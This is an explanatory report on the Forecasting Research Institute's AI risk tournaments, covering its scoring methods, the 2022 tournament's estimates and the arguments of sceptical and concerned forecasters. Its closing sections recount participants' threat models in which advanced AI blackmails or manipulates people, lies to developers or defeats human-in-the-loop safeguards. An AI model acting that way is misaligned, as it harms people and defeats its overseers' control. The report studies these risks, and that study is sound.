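# Forecasting Research Institute tournaments and expert panels on AI, and their use by policymakers

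## The Forecasting Research Institute and how its forecasts are made

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) is a research organisation that asks people for numerical forecasts of future events and, where it can, checks them against what happened. Its subjects include artificial intelligence, biological weapons and nuclear risk. It puts the same questions about AI to domain experts and superforecasters. The domain experts are AI researchers, economists, and people who work at AI companies or in AI policy. Superforecasters have a record of accurate forecasts, mostly on geopolitics, and need not have any special knowledge of AI.

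In FRI's first tournament, in 2022, superforecasters put the risk from AI far lower than AI specialists did. Averaging the two estimates does not help a government much, since a policy that makes sense at one number may look wasteful or reckless at the other. Working out what a government can learn from these forecasts starts with who makes them, how anyone checks them, and what FRI does about questions that nobody alive will be able to check.

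### Who runs it and who pays

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania who has studied forecasting for decades, co-founded the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) and is its chief scientist. FRI introduced itself in December 2022 with a core team of six: Tetlock, Michael Page, Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger, Tegan McCaslin and Zachary Jacobs. Karger, the director of research, also works at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago.

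FRI's founding announcement described Tetlock's earlier research only as a proof of concept. The research had established that some people forecast accurately under clean experimental conditions, but not how to use forecasts in practice. FRI proposed to work on three gaps: low-probability events, outcomes that are far off or unobservable, and topics too complex for a single forecast. Forecasting the risk of an AI catastrophe involves all three.

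Most of FRI's publicly recorded funding comes from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. In October 2021, it funded planning work by Tetlock. Its *Forecasting Research Institute* grant page then records $6,305,675 over three years to advance forecasting "as a tool to improve public policy and reduce existential risk" (the risk of human extinction or of a collapse from which humanity never recovers). Its *Forecasting Research Institute* page for general support records another $10,080,000 over three years, awarded in February 2025, part of it for finding early warning signals. Open Philanthropy also awarded a $75,000 prize for the write-up of the 2022 tournament, $60,000 for an analysis of past forecasting competitions, and $150,000 for a project for forecasters who disagree about AI risk. It recommended $1,071,000 over two years for the panel of AI experts that FRI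 now surveys, to which a private donor, Craig Falls, also contributed. The Open Philanthropy awards with amounts given here total about $17.7 million if none of them overlap.

Coefficient Giving files the panel grant under potential risks from advanced AI, an area it funds because it thinks the risks are serious. The participants supply the estimates, so the funding does not by itself push them up or down, but it probably affects which questions FRI asks. Coefficient Giving closed its Forecasting Fund on 30 March 2026 and says it will keep making key forecasting grants through other funds, including one for AI.

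### What it offers policymakers

Officials already ask experts about AI. For the panel described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), FRI recruits the people policymakers would be most inclined to consult: highly cited computer scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies, and researchers at think tanks. FRI asks all of them the same precisely worded questions, so that officials see the spread of opinion and do not depend on whichever expert they happened to reach.

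Experts like phrases such as "a distinct possibility", which Tetlock told a June conference can mean anything from a 20% to an 80% chance (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026). He thinks the vagueness suits them, because a high-status expert who commits to a number can at best keep their standing and may well lose some by being wrong. At the same session, Karger said that researchers in his own profession tend to begin with the academic literature, when they should begin with the questions policymakers care about.

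FRI also offers conditional forecasts, which estimate one event on the assumption that another happens. *About FRI* mentions policies for reducing nuclear risk as a use for them. An example in Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* shows their advantage over ordinary forecasts. An estimate of emissions under a given carbon tax helps people decide whether to adopt the tax, whereas knowing that a candidate's chance of winning has moved from 45% to 60% doesn't help most people decide what to do.

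### Where superforecasters come from

The superforecaster category originated in Aggregative Contingent Estimation, a forecasting tournament begun around 2011 by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the American intelligence agencies. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited volunteers who gave probabilities for geopolitical events through a website. Anyone who finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a given year became a superforecaster.

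Most superforecasters come from the IARPA tournament. Good Judgment Inc., a company that grew out of the project, also adds the best performers from its public site, Good Judgment Open. FRI recruits superforecasters through the company. It invited 67 to join the AI panel, and 60 took part.

Any top 2% includes some lucky people, but the superforecasters kept their lead over three consecutive years of the tournament, according to a 2015 paper by Barbara Mellers and others. Murphy and colleagues base their case on this paper. If luck alone had put the superforecasters on top, their results would have fallen back towards the average the following year. This is good evidence of a real and lasting skill, but it comes from geopolitical questions whose answers arrived within months or a few years. Whether the skill carries over to forecasts about AI in 2100 is disputed.

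Tetlock attributes superforecasters' skill more to habits than to inside knowledge. They think in probabilities, revise their forecasts when new evidence comes in and commit to numbers. They also seem to spend more time on their forecasts. In the first three rounds of the AI panel, the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on each survey, compared with 44 for the median expert and 29 for the median member of the public. Open Philanthropy credits Tetlock with showing that training forecasters and pooling their answers also improves accuracy, in addition to selecting good forecasters.

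Tetlock's earlier work found that an attentive newspaper reader could at least compete with specialists in predicting political events. In Effective Altruism's *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, he says this does not justify ignoring specialists, and fp21's *Forecasting in Policymaking* quotes him calling forecasting "a complement to expert analysis, not a substitute for it". FRI recruits both specialists and generalist forecasters partly to find out what each group is good at.

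### How a forecast gets its score

A forecast can be scored only if both sides accept the answer to the question. FRI therefore writes resolution criteria in advance, the exact conditions that settle a question one way or the other, and shows them to forecasters with the question. This is difficult, and Murphy and colleagues had to drop a question about the use of AI in school lessons because too many panelists had misunderstood it.

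For a yes-or-no question the standard measure is the Brier score. Write the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, subtract it from the probability, and square the difference. Lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that a bill will pass:

- if the bill passes, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09;
- if the bill fails, the score is (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49.

Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 on every question, so 0.25 is a natural baseline for knowing nothing. A perfect forecaster scores 0.

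Because the error is squared, a forecaster gets her best expected score, which is the lowest, by reporting what she believes. Suppose she believes the probability is 70%. If she reports 70%, she expects a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she exaggerates to 90%, she expects 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, and if she hedges to 50%, she also expects 0.25. When her belief is p and her report is q, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is lowest when q = p. Statisticians call any rule with this property a proper scoring rule. FRI ties prizes on the AI panel to such rules, and Murphy and colleagues cite earlier research in which people with incentives based on them forecast more accurately than people with no incentive. Many panel questions ask for a quantity rather than a yes or no, such as the highest score an AI system will reach on a mathematics test by 2030. For these,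 panelists give a low, a middle and a high estimate, which FRI scores with a different proper rule.

The score on a single forecast is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, because an event may not happen even if 70% was the right probability for it. Forecasts on many questions can be judged on two separate qualities. Calibration means that events to which a forecaster assigns 70% happen about 70% of the time. Resolution, also called informativeness, means that the forecaster gives high probabilities to the events that happen and low ones to those that don't. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution, so the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

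In March 2026, FRI adopted the Brier Index for ForecastBench, its running comparison of AI systems with human forecasters. As Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* explains, the index converts the Brier score to a percentage, with 50% for coin-flip guessing and 100% for perfect foresight. The conversion doesn't change the rankings. ForecastBench uses superforecasters as its human standard, and Tetlock said in June 2026 that AI may soon be very close to the best humans, or past them.

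### Questions that nobody can score yet

A forecast of the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 cannot yet be scored, because no one will know the outcome for more than seventy years. Forecasters therefore get no feedback from which to improve, and a prize paid in 2100 gives little incentive to people who are unlikely to live that long.

Proper scoring rules, which normally reward forecasters for reporting their true beliefs, don't work for questions about human extinction. If extinction happens, no one will be left to score the forecasts, so a forecaster who cares about her score should write 0% whatever she believes.

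Forecasts of rare events would be hard to judge even with a short deadline. If one forecaster says 1%, another says 10%, and the event doesn't happen, they score 0.0001 and 0.01, a difference of about a hundredth of a point. It takes many such questions to tell which forecaster is better, and there are few chances to test forecasts of a global catastrophe.

One way around this is to score the same people on questions with nearer deadlines, then look at the most accurate forecasters' answers to the distant ones. The AI panel's questions have a mix of deadlines for this purpose, some as early as the end of 2025.

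Reciprocal scoring, which FRI listed among its research plans from the start, scores forecasts against other people's judgment instead of the missing outcome. In its simplest form, two groups of capable forecasters consider the same question without talking to each other. Each person predicts the other group's median answer, and closer predictions earn larger rewards. If a forecaster predicts 6% and the other group's median is 4%, her squared error is 0.0004, and she can receive her prize that month. The method is meant to lead her to work out the truth, because she expects the other group to be careful, to have the same evidence, and to be trying to predict what careful people like her will say, which makes the evidence the best guide to their answer.

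That reasoning can fail in two ways. Both groups may share a mistake, and the scoring then rewards everyone for repeating it. The reasoning also assumes that the groups are alike. If a superforecaster believes 1% but expects the experts to say 10%, she must write 10% to win. Her answer then shows how well she understands the experts, but not what she thinks. To learn both, a researcher has to ask for her own forecast separately, and that forecast goes unscored. The predictions still have some value because they show whether each group knows what the other believes.

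A related but looser method is intersubjective resolution, which settles a question by what a defined set of people say about it. In its first round, the AI panel had to forecast whether the average panelist in 2030 would describe AI progress up to then as slow, moderate or rapid. By then the panelists will have watched several more years of AI, so their judgment should be better informed than a guess made today, but it will still be a judgment. A forecast that 30% of panelists will choose "rapid" is different from a 30% chance that progress will be rapid, though the two are easy to confuse. FRI itself ran into this problem in its post *Introducing LEAP*, where readers objected to an error in the framing of such a question. FRI revised both the post and the report, and the commenter titotal published a full account of the mistake.

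### From many answers to one number

FRI usually summarizes a group's forecasts by their median, the middle answer when all are ranked. If five people give 1%, 2%, 3%, 5% and 60%, the median is 3%, while the mean is 14.2%, mostly because of the 60% forecast. The median's resistance to outliers matters a good deal for small probabilities, where an answer can be far too high but never below zero. Researchers have developed more sophisticated ways to combine forecasts, but Murphy and colleagues read that literature as showing that a simple median does quite well across many settings. For questions with several competing scenarios, where each person's probabilities must add up to 100%, they use the mean, because the medians for each scenario might not add up to 100%.

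Pooling forecasts works because individual errors cancel out, which happens only if the errors are somewhat independent. If a whole field has read the same papers and shares the same wrong belief, the median will be wrong too, even though it will look stable. A median also hides splits in opinion. If half of a panel answers 1% and the other half 20%, the median falls between them, at a number nobody gave. FRI reports the forecasts of experts and superforecasters separately, and the AI panel's report also gives the range covering the middle half of answers. That range may be more useful than the median to an official who wants to know how far experts disagree.

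### The studies

The release dates for 2025 follow the list of posts on EA Forum's *Forecasting Research Institute* page.

- June to October 2022: the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which over 200 domain experts and skilled forecasters debated threats to humanity over the next century.
- 2023: a follow-up study in the form of an adversarial collaboration, where people who disagree about AI risk work together to find what divides them.
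- August 2024: a study of conditional trees, which break a distant risk into earlier events that could signal it.
- June 2025 onwards: the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a roughly monthly survey of experts, superforecasters and the public, with a first report on 10 November 2025.
- 1 July 2025: *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, on large language models and biological danger.
- 2 September 2025: a check of the 2022 tournament's near-term forecasts against events.
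- 2026: a study of AI's possible effects on growth, work and inequality, and of the policies that might answer them.
- June 2026: LEAP's eighth wave, or survey round, which FRI published as *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.
- Mid-2026: LEAP's ninth wave, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, on catastrophes, cybercrime and the decline of democracies.

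## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022: design and results

When Karger and Tetlock applied in the summer of 2021 for a grant to run a tournament on threats to humanity, many people were quoting the personal guesses that Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, had published in his book *The Precipice*. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over roughly the next century at one in six, and at one in ten from AI alone. In Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Karger recalls finding little else except some reports on single risks and a survey in which people at a conference had quickly written down their numbers. Definitions also varied, with some authors using "AI risk" to mean that people would find AI annoying and others to mean that it would kill everyone.

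FRI designed the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) to get comparable estimates from a large group. The organisers spent about six months writing definitions. They defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the world's people within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the blogger Scott Alexander doubts whether anything in recorded history would count as a catastrophe. The Black Death and the Mongol conquests each killed about a fifth of the world's people, but over decades.

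Three months before the XPT began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments are ill-suited to existential risk, partly because near-term events are poor proxies for distant ones. FRI therefore also rewarded participants for explaining their forecasts and persuading others.

### Who took part

Tetlock's team recruited partly through an open call on the online forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good and is very concerned about human extinction. The call, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, asked applicants to complete a form by 13 May, including questions about their views on existential risk. Two analysts separately sorted the applicants by publications and work history, and a third person settled disagreements. The experts had published on AI, biological,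 nuclear or climate risk, or had a strong record in industry.

The XPT had 169 participants, but FRI's own pages give different breakdowns of superforecasters and experts. A post Bridget Williams wrote with FRI gives 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, while FRI's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Williams's figures are probably right, because 78 superforecasters answered a survey after the tournament, and 78 out of 80 would be an unusually high response rate.

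For each risk, FRI divided the experts into specialists in that risk, experts in other fields, and people who study existential risk in general. An AI researcher, for example, was a specialist on the AI questions but not on the nuclear ones. Some groups were very small, and Karger remembers only about ten nuclear experts. FRI also surveyed college graduates, mostly in Britain and the United States, on some of the questions to gauge public opinion.

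### Four stages, and what FRI paid for

The tournament ran from June to the end of October 2022 in four stages:

1. Each participant forecast alone, without seeing anyone else's numbers.
2. FRI put participants on teams with people like themselves, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts from all the fields, and asked them to revise.
3. FRI merged these into mixed teams of superforecasters and experts, who argued and revised again.
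4. Each team looked at the other teams' forecasts, and its members could update a last time.

Every participant had to answer the questions about existential risk, for 2030, 2050 and 2100. Each also got 45 randomly selected shorter-run questions, on topics such as AI spending, and could answer more. FRI asked for reasons as well as forecasts at every stage. Teams combined their members' reasons into wikis that gave the best case for the team's median forecast and for plausible higher and lower ones. Participants wrote more than five million words in all.

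No one could score the extinction forecasts, so FRI paid for accuracy on questions that would resolve soon and for persuasive written reasons. For dates after 2030 it used reciprocal scoring, which rewarded participants for predicting what the other experts and superforecasters would say. The open call had promised to reward explanations that moved other people's views "in the right direction". Nobody yet knows the right direction for a question due in 2100, so FRI had to rely on predictions of other people's answers instead.

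Alexander concluded that these incentives probably hadn't pushed the forecasts down. Most of the money depended on other questions, and everyone involved could see that surviving to 2100 would hardly show whether 3% or 0.4% had been the better estimate.

### What the two groups forecast

The all-cause medians come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, and most of the figures for single risks come from Karger's interview. The people in the expert column differ by row, so each row names them.

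| Outcome by 2100 | Which experts | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median | Gap in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, any cause | All experts | 20% | 9% | 11 | 2.2 |
| Extinction, any cause | All experts | 6% | 1% | 5 | 6 |
| Catastrophe from AI | AI specialists | 12% | 2.13% | 9.9 | 5.6 |
| Extinction from AI | AI specialists | 3% | 0.38% | 2.6 | 7.9 |
| Extinction from nuclear war | Nuclear specialists | 0.55% | 0.074% | 0.5 | 7.4 |

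The tournament's forecasts of extinction from AI are easy to confuse with its forecasts of extinction from any cause. Speaking from memory later in the same interview, Karger gave 6% and 1% as the forecasts for AI, but those are the medians for any cause. The median AI specialist put the risk of extinction from AI at 3%.

Among the individual risks, AI divided the groups most in percentage points, and FRI makes the claim only in those terms. The ratios were similar for AI and nuclear war. AI specialists' estimate of the probability of extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters', and nuclear specialists' estimate for nuclear war was more than seven times the superforecasters'. But both groups gave AI higher probabilities, so a similar multiple makes a bigger difference to any calculation of what prevention is worth.

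Superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 4%, almost twice their figure for an AI catastrophe. But they thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction, since a nuclear war would probably leave survivors in remote places. Their estimates for the near future were very low, with a 0.01% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030.

The biological estimates deserve less weight than the rest because teams never debated them. FRI's funders worried that discussing pathogens might help someone cause harm, so FRI left biological catastrophe out of the main tournament and asked about engineered and natural pathogens in a one-off survey afterwards. The superforecasters' median for extinction from an engineered pathogen was 0.01%, about a seventh of their figure for nuclear war. Ord had rated engineered pandemics thirty times as dangerous as nuclear war.

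Experts were more alarmed than superforecasters about some risks but not all. For extinction from causes outside human control, such as an asteroid or a solar flare, experts gave about 0.004% and superforecasters gave practically the same figure. Both groups put the chance of a collapse in world crop production by 2100 at around 6%. Karger takes the agreement on asteroids as evidence that the gap on other risks is not simply due to experts inflating all small probabilities. Where past data existed, both groups used it and gave similar forecasts. The record of asteroid impacts, for example, goes back millions of years, and anyone can estimate a rate from it. Alexander noticed the same pattern in the questions on global warming and on how often the World Health Organization declares emergencies.

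AI has no such record, but the groups disagreed much less about when advanced AI would arrive than about what would follow. The AI specialists' median date for an advanced AI system, which FRI defined by a long list of capabilities, was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. The AI specialists gave a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, and the superforecasters gave 2% or 3%. Karger thinks this difference explains much of the disagreement about risk.

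On other subjects too, experts tended to expect more change than superforecasters did, though not always for the worse. Williams reports that they gave a 12.5% chance of a self-sustaining colony in space by 2100, against 3% for superforecasters, and expected a smaller share of people to live under autocracy (55% against 65.5%). The median expert expected humans to die out in the year 6261, the median superforecaster in 15,000, and the median college graduate in 2500. The graduates also expected only nine billion more births, which would take until the early 2090s at today's rate of about 130 million a year. This doesn't fit with extinction in 2500, probably because many of them imagined a disaster and simply chose a date for it.

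After the tournament, FRI asked participants to forecast AI extinction again, this time assuming that artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI cheap and capable enough to substitute fully for human labour, arrives by 2070. Not everyone answered, so the earlier forecasts given here are only from those who did. The median forecast for 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% among the 78 superforecasters and from 2% to 6% among about twenty AI specialists. For extinction by 2200, on the same assumption, the medians were 3% and 7%. The specialists' median for 2100 was about nine times the superforecasters' without the AGI assumption and six times with it, while for 2200 it was just over twice as high. Much of the gap seems to come from disagreement about whether and when such AI will exist. However, the sample of specialists was small, and this survey did not define extinction.

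FRI also asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the different risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share each time. Even forecasters who thought extinction from AI very unlikely believed that too few people were working on it. But when the survey after the tournament asked participants to divide $50 billion in a world that had so far spent nothing on such risks, superforecasters put nuclear war first and AI second. An official deciding where to spend the next dollar may care more about the groups' agreement on extra funding than about the gap between their forecasts of extinction from AI, 3% and 0.38%.

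### How little the debate moved anyone

Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (*International Journal of Forecasting*) that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, despite the rewards for persuasion.

Karger and colleagues compare two accounts of how participants reasoned. If participants were Bayesians, who revise their probabilities consistently as evidence comes in, the lack of movement in their forecasts is puzzling, because people who share their evidence for months should usually draw closer. In the other account, participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, and did so more freely when their forecasts would not soon be tested. Karger and colleagues favour the second account. The participants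 most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

The overestimate is good evidence of a blind spot. The extreme long-range forecasts are weaker evidence, because someone who expects AI to become dangerous only when it is far more capable should give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. Sceptics had just as little reason to fear that events would soon prove them wrong.

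Participants had more mundane explanations. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster unusually worried about AI, thought the organisers had spread the persuasion over 59 questions when they should have focused it on a few central disputes. Many of his fellow superforecasters suspected that recent progress in AI was hype, and he never found a way to get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. In comments under FRI's announcement, other participants described a debate held entirely in writing among a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, where feedback could take more than a week. One had wanted to set up calls.

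Fixing those defects might not have changed participants' forecasts much. In FRI's follow-up study the next year, participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on AI risk alone, and Karger says they understood each other's arguments but still barely converged. FRI also went back to a few XPT forecasters in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and according to Astral Codex Ten they mostly kept their forecasts.

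The evidence on persuasion covers only the long-run risk questions, because too few people gave both an early and a late forecast on the 45 shorter-run questions for FRI to measure any change. Karger calls this a flaw of the project.

### The people who predicted others best were less worried

Sceptics of AI risk like to cite a finding from the tournament's reciprocal scoring. The participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction from every source. Among AI specialists, the best fifth put an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 3%, a quarter of the figure for all AI specialists. Among superforecasters, the best fifth put extinction from AI at 0.088%, against 0.38% for the whole group.

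These lower estimates deserve extra weight if people who are good at predicting other forecasters' answers are also good at predicting the future. FRI considers that link plausible but unproven, especially for forecasts so far ahead. It also notes that superforecasters beat experts at this task only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, while the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a small community who have spent years discussing forecasts with each other, so their advantage may simply come from knowing each other's views.

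The scoring method may also make people who are worried about AI look like bad judges of others' views, even if they are right about AI. Suppose people tend to assume that others think roughly as they do, and the score depends on the distance in percentage points. The group medians for extinction from AI were 0.38% and 3%. A participant who believes the risk is 0% and assumes everyone agrees is off by three points at most, while one who believes it is 25% and does the same is off by more than twenty. Karger and colleagues found this kind of projection among the strongest believers in AI risk.

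Some of the short-run questions have now resolved, which allows a more direct test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no correlation between accuracy on those questions and beliefs about existential risk.

### Whom the experts represented

About 42% of the XPT's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. People attend these meetups partly because they already worry about extinction, so the sample probably overstates how worried specialists in general are. FRI warns in its report that the experts who signed up cannot be treated as representative of their fields, but most people who quote the 3% figure omit this warning.

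The influence of effective altruism can't explain all of the gap. The nuclear specialists put the chance of extinction from nuclear war at 0.55%, more than five times the 0.1% that Ord, a leading figure in the movement, had given for existential catastrophe from the same cause over a slightly longer period. If the experts had just repeated what people in the movement believed, their figure should have been lower.

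Dropouts may have distorted the sample further. About 51% of the experts left before the end, against 19% of the superforecasters. One reader of FRI's announcement suggested that spending months on a forecasting tournament is normal for a superforecaster but unusual for a professor, and that professors willing to do it may also be more open to unusual ideas about the end of the world. The reader proposed recruiting a comparison group of academics in unrelated subjects who would commit the same amount of time. The XPT had no such group, so it is unclear how much of the experts' pessimism comes from expertise and how much from the kind of person who stays.

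McCluskey also questioned how much the AI specialists knew about AI. He saw only a small part of the tournament, but he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, and thought he knew as much about AI risk as any specialist he met. Alexander suspects that some of the AI experts had hardly come across the arguments about extinction before the tournament. After reading the results, he lowered his own estimate of the chance of AI extinction from 33% to between 20% and 25%, and McCluskey's account was the main reason he did not go lower. If the specialists did lack technical knowledge, that weakens their higher estimates as well as the superforecasters' lower ones.

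Other participants complained that some forecasters made little effort. Some recalled forecasters who gave an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible, and one who expected fewer than a hundred more humans ever to be born. A few such answers would hardly affect a median, though widespread carelessness would. One participant who denied being a superforecaster believed that FRI had counted them as one, and another reported being selected without any relevant qualifications. These are anonymous recollections from people who each saw only a few teammates, and another participant found the best discussions in the later stages, after some of the complainers had stopped taking part.

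Karger responds to the complaints about engagement by saying that critics could make them about any similar study, and that he would like to know how much effort would be enough. He sees no evidence that people would have agreed if they had spent a thousand hours. He more readily concedes problems with the numbers themselves, and says that researchers don't yet know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events. An FRI employee, speaking for himself, admitted that the team had given little thought to whether it asked for odds or percentages, which turned out to make an enormous difference to the public's answers.

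Other forecasters with good records gave different numbers from the superforecasters, so the superforecasters are not a neutral standard either. In the summer of 2022, the public forecasting site Metaculus had a question that closely matched the XPT's question about catastrophe from any cause. Its users put the chance at 30%, higher than the XPT's experts did and more than three times the superforecasters' 9%. Alexander guesses that Metaculus attracts people who already worry about existential risk.

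## The arguments for low and for high estimates of AI risk

FRI's 2023 follow-up left an even fuller record of the arguments than the XPT teams' wikis did. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how FRI brought together 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, who thought the risk small, and 11 "concerned" participants who thought it large, and asked everyone to give the best arguments on both sides. By the end, the median sceptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.12%, and the median concerned participant put it at 20%. The study defined an existential catastrophe as extinction, or a collapse that kept either the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. FRI gave the participants aliases, which appear below.

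The sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work, and the concerned group gave 88%. The two groups disagreed about what such an AI would do and how soon it could do it.

### The case for a low estimate

Perhaps the most common argument for low estimates in the XPT was that killing almost everyone would be logistically difficult. One team pointed out that extinction would require fewer than 5,000 survivors, when two million people live in the Sahara and about ten thousand belong to uncontacted peoples. Another team wrote that even an AI that wanted humans as raw material "would be unlikely to search every small island population and jungle village". A third compared people in remote places to raccoons, which threaten no one and which nobody tries to exterminate. Several countries also have serious armed forces and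 would use them.

The argument assumes that an AI would have to hunt people down, but the worried side replies that it might kill everyone as a side effect. One XPT team imagined an AI that removes oxygen from the air to stop metal corroding, and another imagined one that cools the planet to suit its computers. Living in the Sahara would not protect people from either. Riley, a concerned participant, added that an AI that cared so little about people that it killed most of them would probably not care about sparing the rest.

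The logistical argument has merit, but it explains only part of the gap. FRI also asked for the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years, an outcome that could leave billions of survivors. The median sceptic's forecast rose to 1%, while the median concerned participant gave 32%.

Sceptics also point to past predictions that failed. XPT teams noted that enthusiasts had wrongly predicted the imminent arrival of human-level AI before, and Blake, a sceptic in the 2023 study, compared the worried group's scenarios to the Y2K scare about computers failing at the turn of the millennium. If most predictions of this type fail, a forecaster should start with an estimate close to zero and require a lot of evidence before raising it.

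The argument from past false alarms works only if advanced AI belongs in the same category as them. The concerned group instead compared it to the arrival of a more intelligent species, and noted that the arrival of humans had often led to the extinction of large mammals. A forecaster who starts from that comparison will begin with a high estimate of the risk. Neither comparison fits well, because humans design AI but mammoths did not design humans, and the Y2K bug could not make plans as advanced AI might. The record of failed extinction predictions is also less reassuring than it looks, because if one had been correct, nobody would be alive to consider the record.

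The suspicion that AI is mostly hype has held up worst of the sceptics' premises. McCluskey, whose account Astral Codex Ten quotes, could see why someone who followed AI through headlines would notice 75 years of overstatement. But he thought that by 2022 the field had switched to understating its progress, which is unusual for an industry. Tetlock's remark in June 2026 that AI may soon match or pass the best human forecasters fits McCluskey's view much better than the sceptics'. Rapid progress does not by itself imply extinction, however, and sceptics can still point to the poor record of doom predictions.

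Timing matters a great deal, because the question stops at 2100. When FRI asked in what year AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, the concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Three of the 11 sceptics said never. Since most of them expected AI to beat people at nearly all cognitive work this century, they were allowing for a gap of 350 years or more between that point and AI taking over. They had several reasons:

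- A few important tasks may resist automation for a long time, as happened with self-driving cars.
- Physical skills lag behind mental ones, and power in the physical world requires physical skills.
- Useful training data may run out.
- Companies or governments may decide not to deploy powerful AI widely, or may find it too expensive. Sceptics gave this a 20% chance by 2100, against 4% for the concerned group.

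James, one of the sceptics, said that his view would be substantially different for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century. The median sceptic also gave higher probabilities for later periods, putting the chance of a very bad outcome from AI (extinction, the loss of half the population, or a drop in average well-being below 4 out of 10) at 7.6% before 2100, 12% for the following century and 20% for the eight centuries after that. An official who takes the sceptics' 0.12% forecast to mean that they think AI is safe has therefore misunderstood them.

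The long gap is the weakest part of the sceptics' case. Concerned participants replied that once AI can do the work of human researchers, it will speed up the development of better AI, and that it won't need robots if it can pay, blackmail or manipulate people. FRI interviewed three sceptics about the gap and still lists it as a question for further research. Early events also went against the sceptics on timing. Alexander wrote in July 2023 that the main change since the XPT was that AI might come sooner. He added that Metaculus users had raised their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from AI from 6% to 15% over the previous year.

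The remaining argument for a low estimate is that people respond to danger. One XPT forecaster wrote that "a human will always be kept in the loop to safeguard runaway AI". Others expected regulation, built-in fail-safes, or AI systems that keep each other in check. Dean, another sceptic, thought that AI systems would be poor liars before they became very capable, so developers would catch the dangerous ones in time.

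This works only if the warning comes early and the people who receive it act together. The concerned group doubted that either would happen. Companies profit from moving quickly, and governments fear falling behind rivals. XPT forecasters added that armed forces want decisions faster than a human in the loop can make them. They also said that if AI's abilities jump suddenly, developers may get only a few attempts at making it safe.

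Events in the spring of 2023 gave the sceptics some support. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts during the study, and three of them, including one who went from 60% to 30%, credited the response of politicians and the public to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. But that response consisted of attention and proposals, which are not enough to restrain a company or a government that expects to gain from going ahead.

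### The case for a high estimate

Superforecasters usually begin with how often similar things have happened. Nothing similar to AI that outperforms people at everything has happened yet, so the worried side argues that knowledge of the subject should count for more here than it does in geopolitics. Most newspaper readers have some idea of how wars and elections go, but until recently few people outside the field had any idea how AI systems work. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that those least familiar with AI safety research were also the least concerned about catastrophe. This could be because learning about the problem makes people worry, or because worried people are more likely to learn about it.

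The argument for giving AI specialists more weight depends on AI being the relevant subject. Extinction would probably involve some sort of struggle between AI and humanity, and machine-learning researchers have no special knowledge of war, weapons or how governments behave in a crisis. Superforecasters may well know more about those subjects. It seems reasonable to give the specialists more weight on how capable AI will become and how well its developers can control it, and less on whether humanity would lose such a struggle.

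The worried side also relies on trends. Xander, a concerned participant, estimated that better methods made AI about ten times as efficient every two years, and that increased spending added another factor of ten. XPT teams cited scaling laws, which are observed patterns in how AI models improve as developers use more computing power and data. They also noted that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could do simple arithmetic that nobody had programmed into it. The worried side argues that if such trends continue, AI will pass human ability in one field after another, and that there is no obvious reason for it to stop there.

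Sceptics answered that more computing power alone would not be enough and that the field needed new ideas. Gus thought that better theories of mind and causality would have to come first. But XPT superforecasters and experts gave similar forecasts for AI's scores on three standard tests in 2030. McCluskey, in the account that Astral Codex Ten quotes, took this as a sign that much of the disagreement was over whether high scores showed general intelligence or only narrow practice. He had tried to settle the matter by estimating the share of human thinking that the most general AI could replace. His impression was that it had risen from under 1% to around 10% in a decade, but he never found solid evidence for this.

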